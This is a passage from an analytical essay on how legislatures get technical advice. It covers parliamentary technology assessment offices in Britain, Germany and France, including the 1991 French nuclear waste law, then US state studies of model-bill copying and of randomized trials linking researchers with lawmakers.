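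POST works very differently, as its head explains in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* (Bennett, 2026). Staff first check that no other researchers in parliament are covering a proposed subject. They then rank the proposals, partly by how useful and timely each would be, and discuss a shortlist with the board. A doctoral student funded by an outside research body then has 13 weeks to produce a briefing. The student reads up on the subject, interviews at most 15 people and finishes a first draft by week eight. Two parliamentary colleagues check the draft for impartiality before it goes to outside reviewers, who include academics, people with competing interests and the relevant government department. The finished briefing contains no conclusions or recommendations from POST.

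Letting a department comment on a draft gives the executive some chance to shape what parliament reads, which OTA's founders wanted to avoid. POST limits this risk by consulting people with other views and asking reviewers to comment only on accuracy, impartiality and focus.

Thirty students working 13 weeks each provide seven and a half years of labour annually, almost as much as POST's eight permanent research staff. Bennett writes that POST can cover any subject because it does not need deep expertise of its own. But for the same reason, it normally answers questions only about its recent publications and sends other enquiries to the parliamentary libraries. An MP who asks whether an amendment on battery safety makes technical sense may therefore find nobody at POST who can answer, unless POST has recently written about batteries. In the terms used for Congress, POST adds more to parliament's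 absorptive capacity than to its technical capacity.

Parliament has partly filled this gap with eight "thematic research leads", academics who spend three days a week in Westminster and keep their university posts. One covers artificial intelligence. The leads help answer members' harder questions and draft briefings on legislation, so they do some of what an engineer on a committee's staff would do.

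TAB has more specialists than POST but is less closely tied to parliament. The Bundestag first debated a German version of OTA in 1973 and created one only in 1990. According to a Bundestag handbook, parliament put the office outside its own administration to stay close to existing research, keep the arrangement flexible and reduce the risk of party influence. The contract to run TAB goes out to tender every five years, and the Karlsruhe institute has won it every time. TAB's head does not take instructions from the institute's leadership, which might otherwise use the office to lobby for the institute.

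About every 18 months, the Bundestag's committees and party groups send in 40 to 50 requests, of which TAB can take on about a dozen. TAB proposes a selection, which the research committee must approve by consensus because the governing parties also hold the majority on committees, and a simple vote would let them suppress any subject that might embarrass ministers. Consensus gives the opposition a say, as the even split between the parties on OTA's board did in Washington. In principle, it also lets any party block a subject.

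Once the committee has chosen the topics, politicians stay out of the research. TAB commissions reports from outside specialists, combines them into a study and sets out options without recommending one. The committee then approves the study, which confirms only that TAB has done the work it was commissioned to do. Politicians debate the findings afterwards. This process protects TAB's independence, but a committee that thinks of a question just after a selection round may wait a long time for an answer. TAB has added shorter formats over the past ten years because politicians wanted information sooner.

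### The European Parliament, Denmark and Flanders

The European Parliament's panel for Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA) combines French and German features. It has 27 members of the parliament and has been active since 1987, according to iiab.live's *Science and Technology Options Assessment*, a copy of an encyclopaedia article. The members oversee the programme, and universities, research institutes and consultants under contract help prepare the studies.

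Denmark put more emphasis on the public. Its Board of Technology became known for consensus conferences, in which a small group of ordinary citizens questioned experts over several days and then wrote their own report. Legislators can learn from this what informed voters would accept, which they can't learn from a panel of engineers, but it's less useful for finding a mistake in a definition.

The Danish board lost its place in law in 2012, when the government ended its public funding in that year's budget. OTA had also lost its funding in a budget decision. The Danish board continued as a private foundation, without its guaranteed grant or official role. The Flemish Parliament closed its own technology assessment institute at the end of the same year. *Technology Assessment for Parliaments* observes that public controversies over science seem less intense than when the first offices opened,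 even though the issues are more complex. This may have made such bodies easier to cut.

### The French nuclear waste law of 1991

The clearest link between one of these offices and a statute comes from France. By 1990 nuclear power stations produced about three quarters of the country's electricity, but France had no permanent place for the most dangerous waste, which stays radioactive for thousands of years. The national waste agency, ANDRA, was looking for sites for underground laboratories to study deep burial, and had not consulted the people who lived there. The industry minister, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, later told the Assembly that locals had met the researchers "more often with pitchforks than with roses", especially in western France.

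Prime Minister Michel Rocard suspended the search for a year and said he would like OPECST to study the problem. The governing bureaus of both chambers made the formal request, and OPECST gave the job to Christian Bataille, a Socialist deputy from northern France. He spent seven months on the inquiry and reported in December 1990. On 30 December 1991, Parliament passed the law that now carries his name.

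EPTA's *Management of high activity nuclear wastes*, a short entry in the network's project list, states that the law included "practically all" of Bataille's proposals. The entry names OPECST as the project's leader, so this is probably the office's assessment of its own work. Following the main proposals through parliament is a better test. The Senate committee's report on the bill, *Projet de loi relatif aux recherches sur la gestion des déchets radioactifs* (Revol, 1991), sets out the government's text beside the changes that each chamber made or proposed. Bataille recalled some of his principles in an interview with Cigéomag (2013), a magazine about the burial project.

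| What OPECST wanted in 1990 | The government's bill | The final law |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament should set the rules by law | The government introduced a bill and did not act by decree alone | Parliament must pass a further law before anyone can build a permanent store |
| ANDRA should not be part of the Atomic Energy Commission | Nothing | ANDRA becomes a separate public body under three ministries |
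| People who benefited from nuclear power should deal with its waste | Nothing explicit | Waste management must take account of the rights of future generations |
| Decisions should be open and give local people guarantees | A public inquiry before a laboratory opens | Also consultation before survey work begins, and a local committee at each laboratory |

The change to ANDRA is the best evidence of OPECST's influence. The agency had been part of the Atomic Energy Commission, itself a producer of the waste, since 1979. According to Revol's report, an Assembly committee proposed the amendment on ANDRA's independence, inspired by OPECST's recommendations. The law also let ANDRA define standards for packaging waste. Previously it could only promote them, in consultation with the companies that produced the waste.

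Revol, a senator, was less convinced that ANDRA lacked independence. He pointed out that it received no subsidy and that its customers paid its costs. At its storage site in Normandy, the electricity company EDF paid 64 percent of the running costs and the Atomic Energy Commission only 13 percent. This argument isn't very reassuring, because the customers were the organisations whose waste ANDRA had to accept or refuse. But he also thought visible independence would improve the agency's credibility, and he supported the change.

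For the other provisions, the evidence of influence is mostly that the law resembles the report. Some of the law's content clearly came from elsewhere. ANDRA's new duty to keep an inventory of all radioactive waste in France followed a separate report, which had found that nobody had a list of where the less radioactive waste was. Strauss-Kahn also mentioned recommendations from the government's advisory council on nuclear safety.

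Parliament also corrected the bill's technical language. The government had called its text a bill on research into the "elimination" of radioactive waste. The Assembly changed this to "management" in the title. Revol explained that new processes might make the waste smaller or less harmful but could not get rid of it entirely. His committee also wanted the law to refer to "long-term" storage on the surface, to make clear that storage could last longer than first planned but would not be permanent. Technical expertise is supposed to catch errors like these, but Revol does not credit OPECST with finding them in his account.

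### Did the law keep the options open?

The law ordered up to 15 years of research on three methods: burying the waste deep underground, separating out the longest-lived substances and converting them into shorter-lived ones, and packaging the waste for long storage on the surface. A national commission would assess the research every year. OPECST would propose some of the commission's members and examine its reports. At the end of the period, the government would have to submit an overall assessment and could ask parliament to authorise a permanent store.

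Jean-Louis Masson, an opposition deputy, thought this openness was a pretence. According to the official record of the debate, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (1991), he argued that the bill really dealt only with burial, and that Parliament would end up choosing burial because nobody would have seriously studied anything else. Nearly all the bill's detailed articles concerned the underground laboratories, which gave his argument some support. The environment minister, Brice Lalonde, admitted that the bill could settle only the legal and financial conditions for building the laboratories.

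The planned spending looks more balanced. Revol reported that the state would spend 10 billion francs over 15 years, 40 percent of it on the laboratories and the rest on the other two methods. However, he put separating and converting the waste at 3.5 billion francs, while Strauss-Kahn had told the Assembly that this research would get 70 million a year, or about 1 billion over the 15 years. Revol's total may include projects already under way, in which case the new money was less evenly spread than it seemed.

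Parliament did return to the choice on time, whether or not it was really open. In 2005, a few months before the research period ended, Bataille and Birraux concluded for OPECST that all three methods were valid and called for a new law in 2006, which parliament passed that June. Birraux later explained that the 1991 law had set a framework for research, while the 2006 law was meant for carrying out storage and conversion projects on an industrial scale. The 2006 law also gave OPECST the job of reviewing the national plan for radioactive waste, which the office still does. OPECST's *Audition publique sur le 5ème Plan national de gestion des matières* (2024) records a hearing on the fifth plan.

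The drafters planned from the start to revise the statute, so the need to replace it after 15 years does not mean it was badly drafted. They did not know which method would work, so they set a timetable for finding out. That seems a sensible way to legislate on an uncertain technology.

Bataille knew the subject extremely well, but he ended up judging a policy he had helped to create. He wrote the report that led to the law, helped take the bill through parliament, and 15 years later co-wrote OPECST's assessment of the results. The national commission provided a more independent check, although OPECST helped choose its members.

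### Did it matter that a legislator wrote the report?

OTA had to hand its findings to committee staff in Washington and rely on the staff to understand them. In Paris, Bataille was both the expert and the legislator on the waste bill, so the knowledge did not have to pass from one person to another. He presented the bill to the Assembly for the committee that examined it, which also proposed the amendment on ANDRA. Bataille and Revol (1991) then reported together for the joint committee that reconciled the two chambers' versions. The government later appointed Bataille as a mediator to talk to communities that might host a laboratory, and a new government kept him on in 1993.

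This probably helps explain why the law came only a year after the report, compared with five years for OTA's study of lie detectors. It may also explain why parliament added the reform of ANDRA, which the government had left out of its bill and a ministry might have found easier to postpone.

But the government also badly needed a solution. Its suspension of the search ran out in February 1991, two months after the report appeared, and it could not simply send the researchers back. Rocard had asked for the study, Bataille belonged to the governing party, and ministers control most of what the French parliament debates. Under those conditions, a good report by an outside scientist might also have led to a law.

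Strauss-Kahn told deputies that they owed most of the work on the question to OPECST and Bataille, and he hoped that other laws would start the same way. He was asking them to pass his bill at the time, so some flattery is to be expected. His account still differs from the usual order of events in a parliamentary system, where ministers write a bill and members react to it. In this case a parliamentary office persuaded the government that it needed a law, though some deputies thought the government could have managed without one.

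OPECST had published 240 reports by June 2023, and Bataille's is the one people remember. Showing that legislators make better authors would require comparing reports whose authors later handled a related bill with those whose authors did not. Without that comparison, the safest conclusion is that the government's predicament created the demand for a law, and that Bataille's work on both the report and the bill helped get particular proposals into it.

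### A standing role in bioethics

The French parliament passed major laws on bioethics, which covers matters such as embryo research, in 1994, 2004, 2011 and 2021. These laws give OPECST the formal task of evaluating how they are working. The 2004 law also asked the office to report on research using embryonic and adult stem cells. Since 2011 the national biomedicine agency has presented its annual report to OPECST.

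OTA had no comparable right to be heard, and its reports often came too late, whereas OPECST can anticipate a bioethics review years ahead. The requirement guarantees that OPECST will report, but not that anyone will follow its advice. OPECST filed its evaluation of the 2021 law in June 2026 (*Rapport d'information*, 2026). The evaluation's influence can be seen only if parliament revises the law again, and even then researchers would have to separate OPECST's proposals from those of doctors, patients, churches and the government.

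### What legislators do with the reports

Bennett draws on a 2023 review of research on legislatures by Ouimet and colleagues, which sorts the use of evidence into three main types. In instrumental use, evidence helps to make a decision, as when a finding leads to an amendment. In conceptual use, evidence helps a member understand a subject better, perhaps without changing any particular vote. In symbolic use, someone cites evidence for strategic reasons, for example to support a position they already hold. Weiss found a good deal of symbolic use among committee staff in Washington.

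The French amendment on ANDRA is a fairly clear case of instrumental use. Grunwald, who heads TAB, gives three German examples. After a study of nanotechnology, the Bundestag called on the government in 2003 to fund research into whether very small particles harm health. A study of the effects of a long power cut predicted many deaths within days and led to a review of civil protection. TAB's work on changing the clocks twice a year reached the European Parliament through the Christian Democrats. In 2019 the parliament voted to end the clock changes, subject to agreement among member states.

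These effects are real, but none of them changed the text of a German statute. The clock change also had many other opponents, so not all the credit belongs to TAB's report. Grunwald says that most TAB studies work less directly, especially when a technology is new and the parties haven't yet decided what they think of it. For example, members have used TAB's reports as source material in debates on food waste and data mining. Helping members learn may well be the most valuable thing the office does, because people are easier to inform before they have taken a side. The effect is also very hard to measure, since a member who read a report two years earlier may not remember where an idea came from.

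Between January and July 2025, POST counted citations of its research in 54 parliamentary debates, committee reports and library briefings, including a debate on the Mental Health Bill. In roughly the same period, 112 publications outside parliament cited it. Bennett notes that the parliamentary figure is too low, because a debate counts once however many members mention POST, and because the count misses private meetings and uncredited use of its research.

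A more serious limitation of the count is that a citation does not show how the committee used the briefing. Committees take facts from POST's briefings to define terms, explain difficult ideas and sometimes choose what to investigate. They also quote POST in their recommendations to strengthen their case to the government. A committee that does this may have changed its mind after reading the briefing, or it may have decided first and then looked for support. Distinguishing the two would require knowing what its members thought before they read it.

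Bennett and Grunwald both run the offices they describe. Neither compares laws the office helped to inform with similar laws it didn't, so their accounts can show that legislators use the work but not that it improves the laws. Ouimet and colleagues are also cautious in their review. They call stronger nonpartisan research capacity in legislatures "likely to be a promising way forward", which is a weaker claim than saying it has been shown to work.

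The offices' recent work on artificial intelligence fits the same pattern. In July 2025 three members cited POST in a debate on generative AI in schools. A House of Lords committee used its research in a report on how AI and creative technology companies can grow, and POST placed a doctoral student with the House of Commons science committee to help with its inquiry into governing AI. TAB has studied what ChatGPT means for education, though Grunwald does not describe the Bundestag using the study. British legislators have clearly used this advice to debate AI and question ministers about it, but none of these examples involves the wording of an AI law.

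## Do better-staffed legislatures write different laws?

The fifty US state legislatures are easier to compare than national parliaments because they share a federal constitution and a national economy, and dozens of them often pass laws on the same subject within a few years. But their resources are very unequal. California's members work full-time with large staffs, while the Texas legislature meets every other year for at most 140 days. Election Law Blog's *It's not just ideology* gives an older estimate that in 17 states the average legislator works half-time and has one staffer.

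Political scientists use the term "legislative professionalism" for a legislature's capacity, not its members' skill, as Rocca, Krebs and McArthur (2023) stress in *The Consequences of Legislative Professionalism in U.S. State Legislatures*. Peverill Squire's widely used index of professionalism combines staff spending, session length and members' pay. It treats all staff spending alike, so a press officer raises a state's score as much as a chemist on the same salary.

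Professionalism also changes over time, so researchers can compare a state with its own past as well as with other states. In 1966 California's voters gave their legislature control over its own calendar and salaries, and reforms followed across the country. In 1990 California's voters limited the number of terms members could serve.

### Measuring copied text

If staff help lawmakers adapt laws to their own state, better-staffed legislatures should copy less from other states. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018) tested this with the texts of nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014. The policies included life sentences for a third felony and rules against school bullying. Three concerned technology: electronic signatures, the recycling of old electronics, and the sale of e-cigarettes to minors.

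They measured copying with cosine similarity, a common way to detect plagiarism. Software strips each bill of numerals, punctuation and common words such as "the," then counts how often each remaining word appears. The similarity between bills A and B is:

cos(A, B) = Σ AᵢBᵢ ÷ (√ΣAᵢ² × √ΣBᵢ²)

Aᵢ and Bᵢ count how many times word i appears in each bill. Suppose two short recycling bills contain only three different words after the software has stripped them.

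| Word | Count in bill A | Count in bill B |
|---|---|---|
| manufacturer | 2 | 2 |
| recycle | 1 | 2 |
| television | 2 | 1 |

The top of the formula multiplies the two counts for each word and adds the results, which gives (2 × 2) + (1 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 8. The bottom adjusts for length. Squaring bill A's counts, adding them and taking the square root gives √9 = 3, and bill B also gives 3. The similarity is 8 ÷ (3 × 3), or about 0.89. Scores range from 0, for bills with no words in common, to 1, for bills with the same words in the same proportions.

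Hansen and colleagues multiplied the scores by 100 and compared each law with every earlier state's law on the same policy. They kept each law's highest score, assuming that it identified the most likely source. The average was 63. Indiana's law on leaving unwanted babies with emergency staff scored 71 against the Texas law. Indiana reused whole passages but changed the rule on the baby's age and protected the identity of the person who left the baby.

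Two laws can have a high score and still differ in an important way. Oklahoma's self-defence law scored 88 against Florida's, yet it extended legal protection to people who use deadly force at work. The method also ignores word order. And because the software removes numerals, a state could multiply a pollution limit by ten without changing the score.

### Less professional legislatures copied more

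States that adopt a policy may differ from those that don't, so Hansen and colleagues first estimated how likely each state was to adopt a policy in a given year. They then adjusted for that likelihood when estimating how much the adopters copied. They tested each measure of resources separately.

| Measure | Change in similarity score | Predicted gap between extremes |
|---|---|---|
| Squire's index | −3.49 per unit | 21 points lower in California than in New Hampshire |
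| A similar index by Bowen and Greene | −2.33 per unit | 14 points lower in California than in New Hampshire |
| Staff spending | −0.48 per $100,000 per legislator | 26 points lower in California than in New Hampshire |
| Session length | −0.03 per day over two years | 12.5 points lower in New York than in Wyoming |
| Members' pay | −0.07 per $1,000 | 15 points lower in California than in New Mexico |

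All five results are statistically significant. The article's text gives the effect of $100,000 in staff spending as 4.8 points, but this looks like an error, since its table and the 26-point gap both imply 0.48.

The effect is usually smaller than comparisons between the extremes suggest. In 2010 New Hampshire spent $70,000 per legislator and California more than $5.5 million, while the average across the study was about $650,000. A difference of $700,000, roughly one standard deviation, would lower the score by only about three points, whereas a model bill on the subject raised it by more than nine.

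When Hansen and colleagues put staff spending, session length and pay into the same model, only staff spending still had a significant effect, at −0.39 points per $100,000. But their data violated one of the method's statistical assumptions, and in a version without that assumption, the estimate shrank to −0.21 and was no longer significant. The effect of the overall index was still significant, at −2.18 points per unit. They call the evidence on staff spending "suggestive rather than conclusive."

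Other features of the study may make resources look more important than they are. The second step does not adjust for a state's population or wealth, and a big, rich state may need different laws however many staff it has. The first state to adopt a policy also gets a score of zero because it had no earlier law to copy, and some of these states had well-resourced legislatures, as California did when it passed the first electronic waste law in 2003. However, leaving California out altogether did not change the main results.

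### Who passes business's model bills?

A state that seems to copy another state may be copying an interest group. Jansa and Garrett (2015), in *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues*, compared Oklahoma's self-defence law with a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). Oklahoma's law scored 95 out of 100 for similarity to the model bill and 88 for similarity to Florida's law.

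ALEC brings companies and mostly Republican state lawmakers together to write model bills. In the early 2010s companies paid between $7,000 and $25,000 a year to belong, and legislators paid $50. Member legislators could get finished bills, expert witnesses and answers to research questions, often within hours. A legislature's own staff would otherwise provide these. Hertel-Fernandez, in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), argues that ALEC therefore has most influence where lawmakers have little help of their own, especially if they already sympathise with business.

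Some lawmakers describe it this way too. Gene Whisnant, an Oregon representative, called ALEC "a great resource." His only staff were his wife, who worked half-time, and a part-time aide. Patrick Hope, a Virginia Democrat, had seen fellow progressives introduce ALEC bills without realising how they might affect workers. "We don't have the staff, we don't know what we don't know," he said.

On the other hand, the political scientist Lynda Powell has argued that interest groups have more influence in professional legislatures, because seats there are worth more and campaigns cost more. But her argument is about money, and ALEC makes no campaign contributions, so it is a good case for studying the influence of ready-made text.

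Hertel-Fernandez used an internal ALEC scorecard from 1995, which listed 231 enactments of its model bills. Virginia had the most, with 21, and the median state had three. He compared 49 states, leaving out Kentucky because its legislature did not meet that year, and measured capacity in three ways:

- the time that legislators said they spent on campaigning, casework and similar tasks, divided by the time they spent on policy
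- legislative spending per member, not counting members' salaries
- an index of professionalism

All three pointed in the expected direction. His model predicts about 14 ALEC laws in a state whose legislators spend the least time on policy, and about two where they spend the most. Raising professionalism by one standard deviation lowers the prediction by nearly two laws. The model also predicts eight laws for the most conservative state government and three for the most liberal. The result for time is the hardest to interpret, because legislators who get bills ready-made don't need to spend as much time writing them.

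The predicted difference between the least and most professional legislatures was eleven laws in the most conservative state but only three in the most liberal one. Hertel-Fernandez takes this as evidence that low capacity and conservatism reinforce each other, but his figures support this only weakly. The model works in proportions, so the same effect removes more laws from a state that passes many. For example, halving the number of laws removes six from a state that passes twelve but only two from a state that passes four. The model's test for an extra, combined effect was not statistically significant. It's safer to say that low capacity makes a difference mainly where lawmakers already want what ALEC offers.

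He also examined 1,236 legislators in ten states. Those with no committee leadership roles took about 17 percent of the bills they sponsored from ALEC, compared with 7 percent for those with three or more. Committee leaders usually have more staff, which fits his theory, but they also have more experience and better political connections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staff.

### Introducing a bill and passing it

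Mary Kroeger's result appears to be the opposite. According to Jansa and Garrett, she found that legislators with more experience and resources were more likely to introduce ALEC bills, as were conservatives.

The two findings may be compatible, because Hertel-Fernandez measured ALEC's share of each legislator's bills. Suppose a committee chair with several aides sponsors 100 bills and takes 7 percent of them from ALEC, while a new member sponsors ten and takes 17 percent. The chair has introduced seven ALEC bills and the new member about two, so the chair is more likely to introduce at least one, even though the new member relies more on ALEC.

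Legislatures also introduce far more model bills than they pass. By ALEC's count, states introduced 826 bills based on its models in 2009 and enacted 115. In 1995, California (41 bills) and New York (37) were among the states that introduced the most but enacted the fewest. A professional legislature has time to consider thousands of bills, so ALEC's allies can easily get one introduced, but they then have to get it past committees whose staff can check where it came from and what it would do. Both states were also fairly liberal, so politics probably stopped many of the bills.

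A legislator may introduce a model bill only to have something to show voters. To account for this, Hertel-Fernandez repeated his analysis of individual legislators using only bills that became law. Legislators without leadership roles still relied on ALEC more than those with them.

### Capacity and delegation

Staff may also affect how much a law leaves to agencies. *Deliberate Discretion?*, by John Huber and Charles Shipan, gives the standard theory. A legislature that distrusts an agency has a reason to give it detailed instructions, but needs staff and time to work them out. Without enough of either, it may have to write a vague law even if it would prefer a precise one. A well-resourced legislature can write a precise law, but may still leave decisions to an agency it trusts or can control in some other way.

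*The Design of Laws Across Separation of Powers Systems*, a chapter of Huber and Shipan's 2002 book, tests their theory on every state law enacted over two years that affected recipients of Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Huber and Shipan measured how detailed the laws were by counting words, according to Wikisum's *Huber and Shipan*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book. They concluded that states delegate less when the legislature has more capacity or disagrees more with the executive, and that the two can reinforce each other.

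The length of a law is usually a poor guide to its precision, though it is more informative when all the laws being compared deal with the same programme. Length can also mislead when legislatures copy. A part-time legislature that passes a long, detailed model bill would appear to have high capacity if judged by word count, even though it supplied almost none of the detail itself.

A legislature can write a more detailed law without delegating less, because the law can settle some questions precisely and leave others to an agency. *Legislating for Litigation*, a study of Congress, found that when Congress relied heavily on private lawsuits to enforce a law, it wrote the law in about twice as much detail and was also much more likely to let an agency write rules.

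### Do changes within a state show the effect of capacity?

Following one state over time removes the differences between states that stay constant, such as their constitutions and, largely, their political cultures.

Boushey and McGrath (2016), in *Experts, Amateurs, and Bureaucratic Influence in the American States*, studied almost 300,000 rules that state agencies adopted from 1990 to 2010, leaving out Texas because it had too many to collect. They used pay as a stand-in for expertise, arguing that better-paid jobs attract more capable people. Senior state officials earned about $87,000 on average and legislators about $29,000, in 2000 dollars.

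When the gap in a state widened by $1,000, its agencies proposed about one more rule a year. In Louisiana the gap ranged from about $46,000 to $97,000, a difference that predicts almost 60 more proposed rules a year. Boushey and McGrath conclude that cutting back a legislature shifts decisions to agencies and does not necessarily make government smaller. Their data can't show whether legislators delegated more or agencies did more on their own. The number of rules is also a loose measure of an agency's freedom, since a very precise statute may require the agency to write ten rules.

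Legislative spending per member, the measure closest to staffing, had no systematic effect in this study, and neither did session length. Boushey and McGrath think pay is a better measure of expertise. But salary mainly affects who runs for office and how much time they can give to the job, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of hiring an engineer to advise legislators.

State legislatures wrote more specific charter school laws after adopting term limits, which push experienced members out. If capacity were all that mattered, the laws should have become vaguer. Vakilifathi (2017), in *Term-limited legislators use lawmaking to keep a closer hold on policy implementation*, collected more than 6,500 sentences from 42 states' laws on approving, renewing and closing charter schools, which are public schools with more freedom than ordinary ones. Once a state had adopted term limits,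 its legislature added 21 percent more mandatory words, such as those requiring an official to follow a procedure.

Vakilifathi's explanation is that legislators who must leave office soon can't supervise an agency for years, so they write their instructions into the law. Vannoni and colleagues found that laws became more detailed after agencies gained independence. Both suggest that legislators write more detailed laws when they expect to have less control later, whether or not they know more about the subject.

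The term-limits evidence also has weaknesses. Charter schools are one narrow subject, and many of the duties in these laws fall on local school boards rather than state agencies. States that adopted term limits may also have been changing in other ways. Some of the new mandatory language may have been copied, since Hansen and colleagues found about four points more copying in states with term limits in the version of their model with weaker assumptions. Boushey and McGrath found no state where term limits led agencies to adopt more rules, although agencies in Arizona and Ohio proposed more in the year the limits took effect.

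### Is copied law worse law?

Copying can spread mistakes. Missouri's legislature passed a bill requiring background checks on people who help others sign up for health insurance. The governor vetoed it because it referred to the wrong federal statute, an error lawmakers had copied from an ALEC model bill. Anyone who looked up the reference could easily have found the mistake, but apparently nobody checked it before the bill passed.

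Text that works in one state can also fail in another. Indiana's religious freedom law of 2015 combined provisions worded similarly to ones that South Carolina and Texas had passed separately. Together they allowed businesses to discriminate legally against gay and transgender customers, and the legislature quickly amended the law after an outcry. Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022) reports a related criticism, that lawmakers who borrow a text may overlook conflicts with their state's existing laws. It also cites journalists who found 10,000 bills copied wholesale from model legislation over eight years, 2,100 of which became law.

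But copying is sensible for some technologies. Every state passed a law on electronic transactions, most of them between 1999 and 2009, and a national commission on uniform state laws supplied a model. When a customer in Ohio signs a contract online with a company in Oregon, both benefit if the two states define an electronic signature the same way. A well-staffed legislature that rewrote the definition to suit itself would get a lower similarity score and probably a worse law. The National Press Foundation's *How to Report on “Copycat Legislation,” from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* notes that most bills on opioids similarly use a standard definition of the drugs.

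Whoever writes a model bill may have both useful knowledge and something to gain. Reynolds American, a tobacco company, wrote a model ban on selling e-cigarettes to minors. Hansen and colleagues trace the model text for electronic waste laws to Dell, the computer maker, and to a group called Electronic TakeBack. Dell knows what is inside a computer and how to take it apart, but it also has an interest in whether manufacturers or customers pay for collection, which these laws decide. A legislature could reasonably accept Dell's technical definitions and reject its division of the costs, but it would need someone able to tell the two apart.

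### When detail helps

If a recycling law lists televisions, computers and batteries, a manufacturer will find it hard to persuade the agency that televisions don't count. But the list won't cover devices invented later. A law covering "electronic products as defined by the agency" lets the agency add new devices, but also gives it more freedom to weaken the law.

Whether a legislature should write a precise definition or delegate it depends partly on how quickly the legislature can correct a mistake. Lawmakers who meet all year and have staff following an industry can risk writing precise definitions, because they can amend one soon after it goes wrong. A legislature that meets every other year may have to leave a mistake in place for two years. Delegating a fast-changing definition may therefore be sensible for a part-time legislature, even though studies of discretion would count it as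 a sign of weakness.

### Staff in general and technical staff in particular

These studies all measure general capacity, and none isolates the effect of scientists and engineers. Huber and Shipan studied a health programme and Vakilifathi studied schools. Hansen and colleagues included three technology policies but combined them with the other nine when estimating the effect of resources.

Technical staff might not affect copying in the same way as staff in general. An engineer who understood a model bill might rewrite a bad definition, which would lower the similarity score, or advise the legislature to keep a good one, which would raise it. Both actions would be equally useful in terms of absorptive capacity.

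Researchers could test this better by taking a model bill with a known technical mistake and identifying which of the states that considered it corrected the mistake before passing the law. They could then check whether those states had technical staff, had heard from an outside expert, or had caught the mistake by chance.

This approach would suit AI bills, which many states consider at about the same time. Cosine similarity would suit them less well, because the version Hansen and colleagues used ignores numerals. It could miss even a hundredfold change to a training-compute threshold, the number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a law applies to an AI model.

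## Do lawmakers use expert help when they get it?

Well-staffed state legislatures differ from others in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of expert help. Several research teams have tested this effect more directly by giving help to randomly chosen officials and not to others. Random selection makes the two groups similar on average at the start, so if they later behave differently, the help is probably the reason.

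### Researchers on call for Congress

In 2019, Crowley, Scott and colleagues ran the first trial of this kind in the US Congress, reported in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021). They recruited 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers, all working on policy for children and families. They randomly assigned some of the offices and researchers to a programme called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, and the rest to a cheaper alternative.

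In the offices that got the programme, a "policy associate" asked staff about their goals and what they needed to know. The associate then set up a meeting with a few researchers who knew the subject, chosen from a network trained in how Congress works and what the lobbying rules allow. Afterwards the researchers might write a fact sheet, brief staff, testify, or comment on the wording of a bill. In the control group, offices got research material that was already public, and researchers got a standard training course.

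Only about 16 percent of these offices employed anyone with a doctorate, so most had little scientific training of their own. The associates also found suitable experts and made introductions, as OTA's staff may once have done for committees. Committees called fewer university and think tank witnesses after 1995.

Crowley and colleagues then read the child and family bills that the offices introduced over the next six months. They found research language, such as references to studies, statistical results or calls for new research, in 108 of 405 bills. They report that "23.30% more" of the treated offices than of the control offices introduced at least one such bill. Treated offices were no more likely to introduce child and family bills in general, and the two groups had not differed in the six months before the trial.

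Crowley and colleagues counted the offices that sponsored any bills with research language, so an office with five such bills counted the same as an office with one. Other accounts often get this result slightly wrong. Penn State, where the programme is based, announced that treated offices had sponsored over 20 percent more of these bills, as if the study had counted bills.

The 23.3 percent figure is also ambiguous, because it could be a gap in percentage points or a relative increase. Across both groups, 65 percent of offices introduced a bill with research language. If the groups were equal in size, a gap of 23.3 percentage points would mean that about 77 percent of treated offices and 54 percent of the others did so, while a relative increase of 23.3 percent would mean about 72 and 58 percent. The first reading is more plausible, because a 14-point gap among so few offices could easily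 arise by chance, and Crowley and Scott call the difference statistically significant in a 2023 magazine article, *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*.

The text of the 2021 paper gives no margin of error for this result. The published percentages imply that the team counted 92 offices. A rough calculation with 46 in each group gives a range of 4 to 42 percentage points for the true effect. The programme probably had an effect, but the trial was too small to estimate its size precisely.

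Research language in a bill also doesn't mean the bill is sound. A sponsor can cite a weak study or misread a strong one. The Senate committee that garbled OTA's polygraph example in 1988, for instance, would have scored well on a measure like this. The measure also counts bills that merely order an agency to do research.

Crowley and Scott point out that bills with research language tend to pass more often. Federal bills on behavioural health that cited scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law as those that did not. *Evidence use in child welfare policy tied to legislative success across states* (Buttikofer, 2026) describes a similar but much smaller difference among 27,703 state bills on child abuse and neglect. But experienced sponsors may be good at both citing research and getting bills passed. Passage also doesn't show that a bill is well drafted, since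 plenty of badly drafted bills pass.

The people who tested the programme also run it, so a trial by someone else would be valuable. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) cites an independent ethnography in which offices found the researchers' answers helpful and planned to keep asking. Answering requests also takes researchers little time. In an earlier pilot, about 30 researchers volunteered 288 hours to answer 79 requests from ten offices, which is less than four hours per request, not counting the time of the staff who ran the pilot.

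The trial tested volunteers from outside Congress, not employees, and it covered a subject most legislators already know something about. An aide with children can probably follow a study of preschools without much help. The same aide would know less about cryptography, so an hour with a cryptographer might help more, or the aide might not understand enough of the conversation to use it.

### Seventy-five emails

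Much of the same team also tested the SCOPE model, which reaches far more people (Scott, Collier and colleagues 2023, *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*). In this model, researchers use their own names to email legislators short fact sheets and offer to answer questions. During the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, the team sent up to 75 emails each to 3,034 state legislators on health committees, and to those legislators' staff. Another 1,016 legislators got none.

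The team then used software to search the legislators' social media posts about COVID-19 for some 200 research phrases. Legislators who got the emails wrote 24 percent more posts containing such phrases, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 48 percent. The absolute change was very small. Over 16 months, legislators averaged 1.36 of these posts without the emails and 1.59 with them, so a year of emails added about a quarter of a post per legislator. Around 70 percent of the legislators wrote none.

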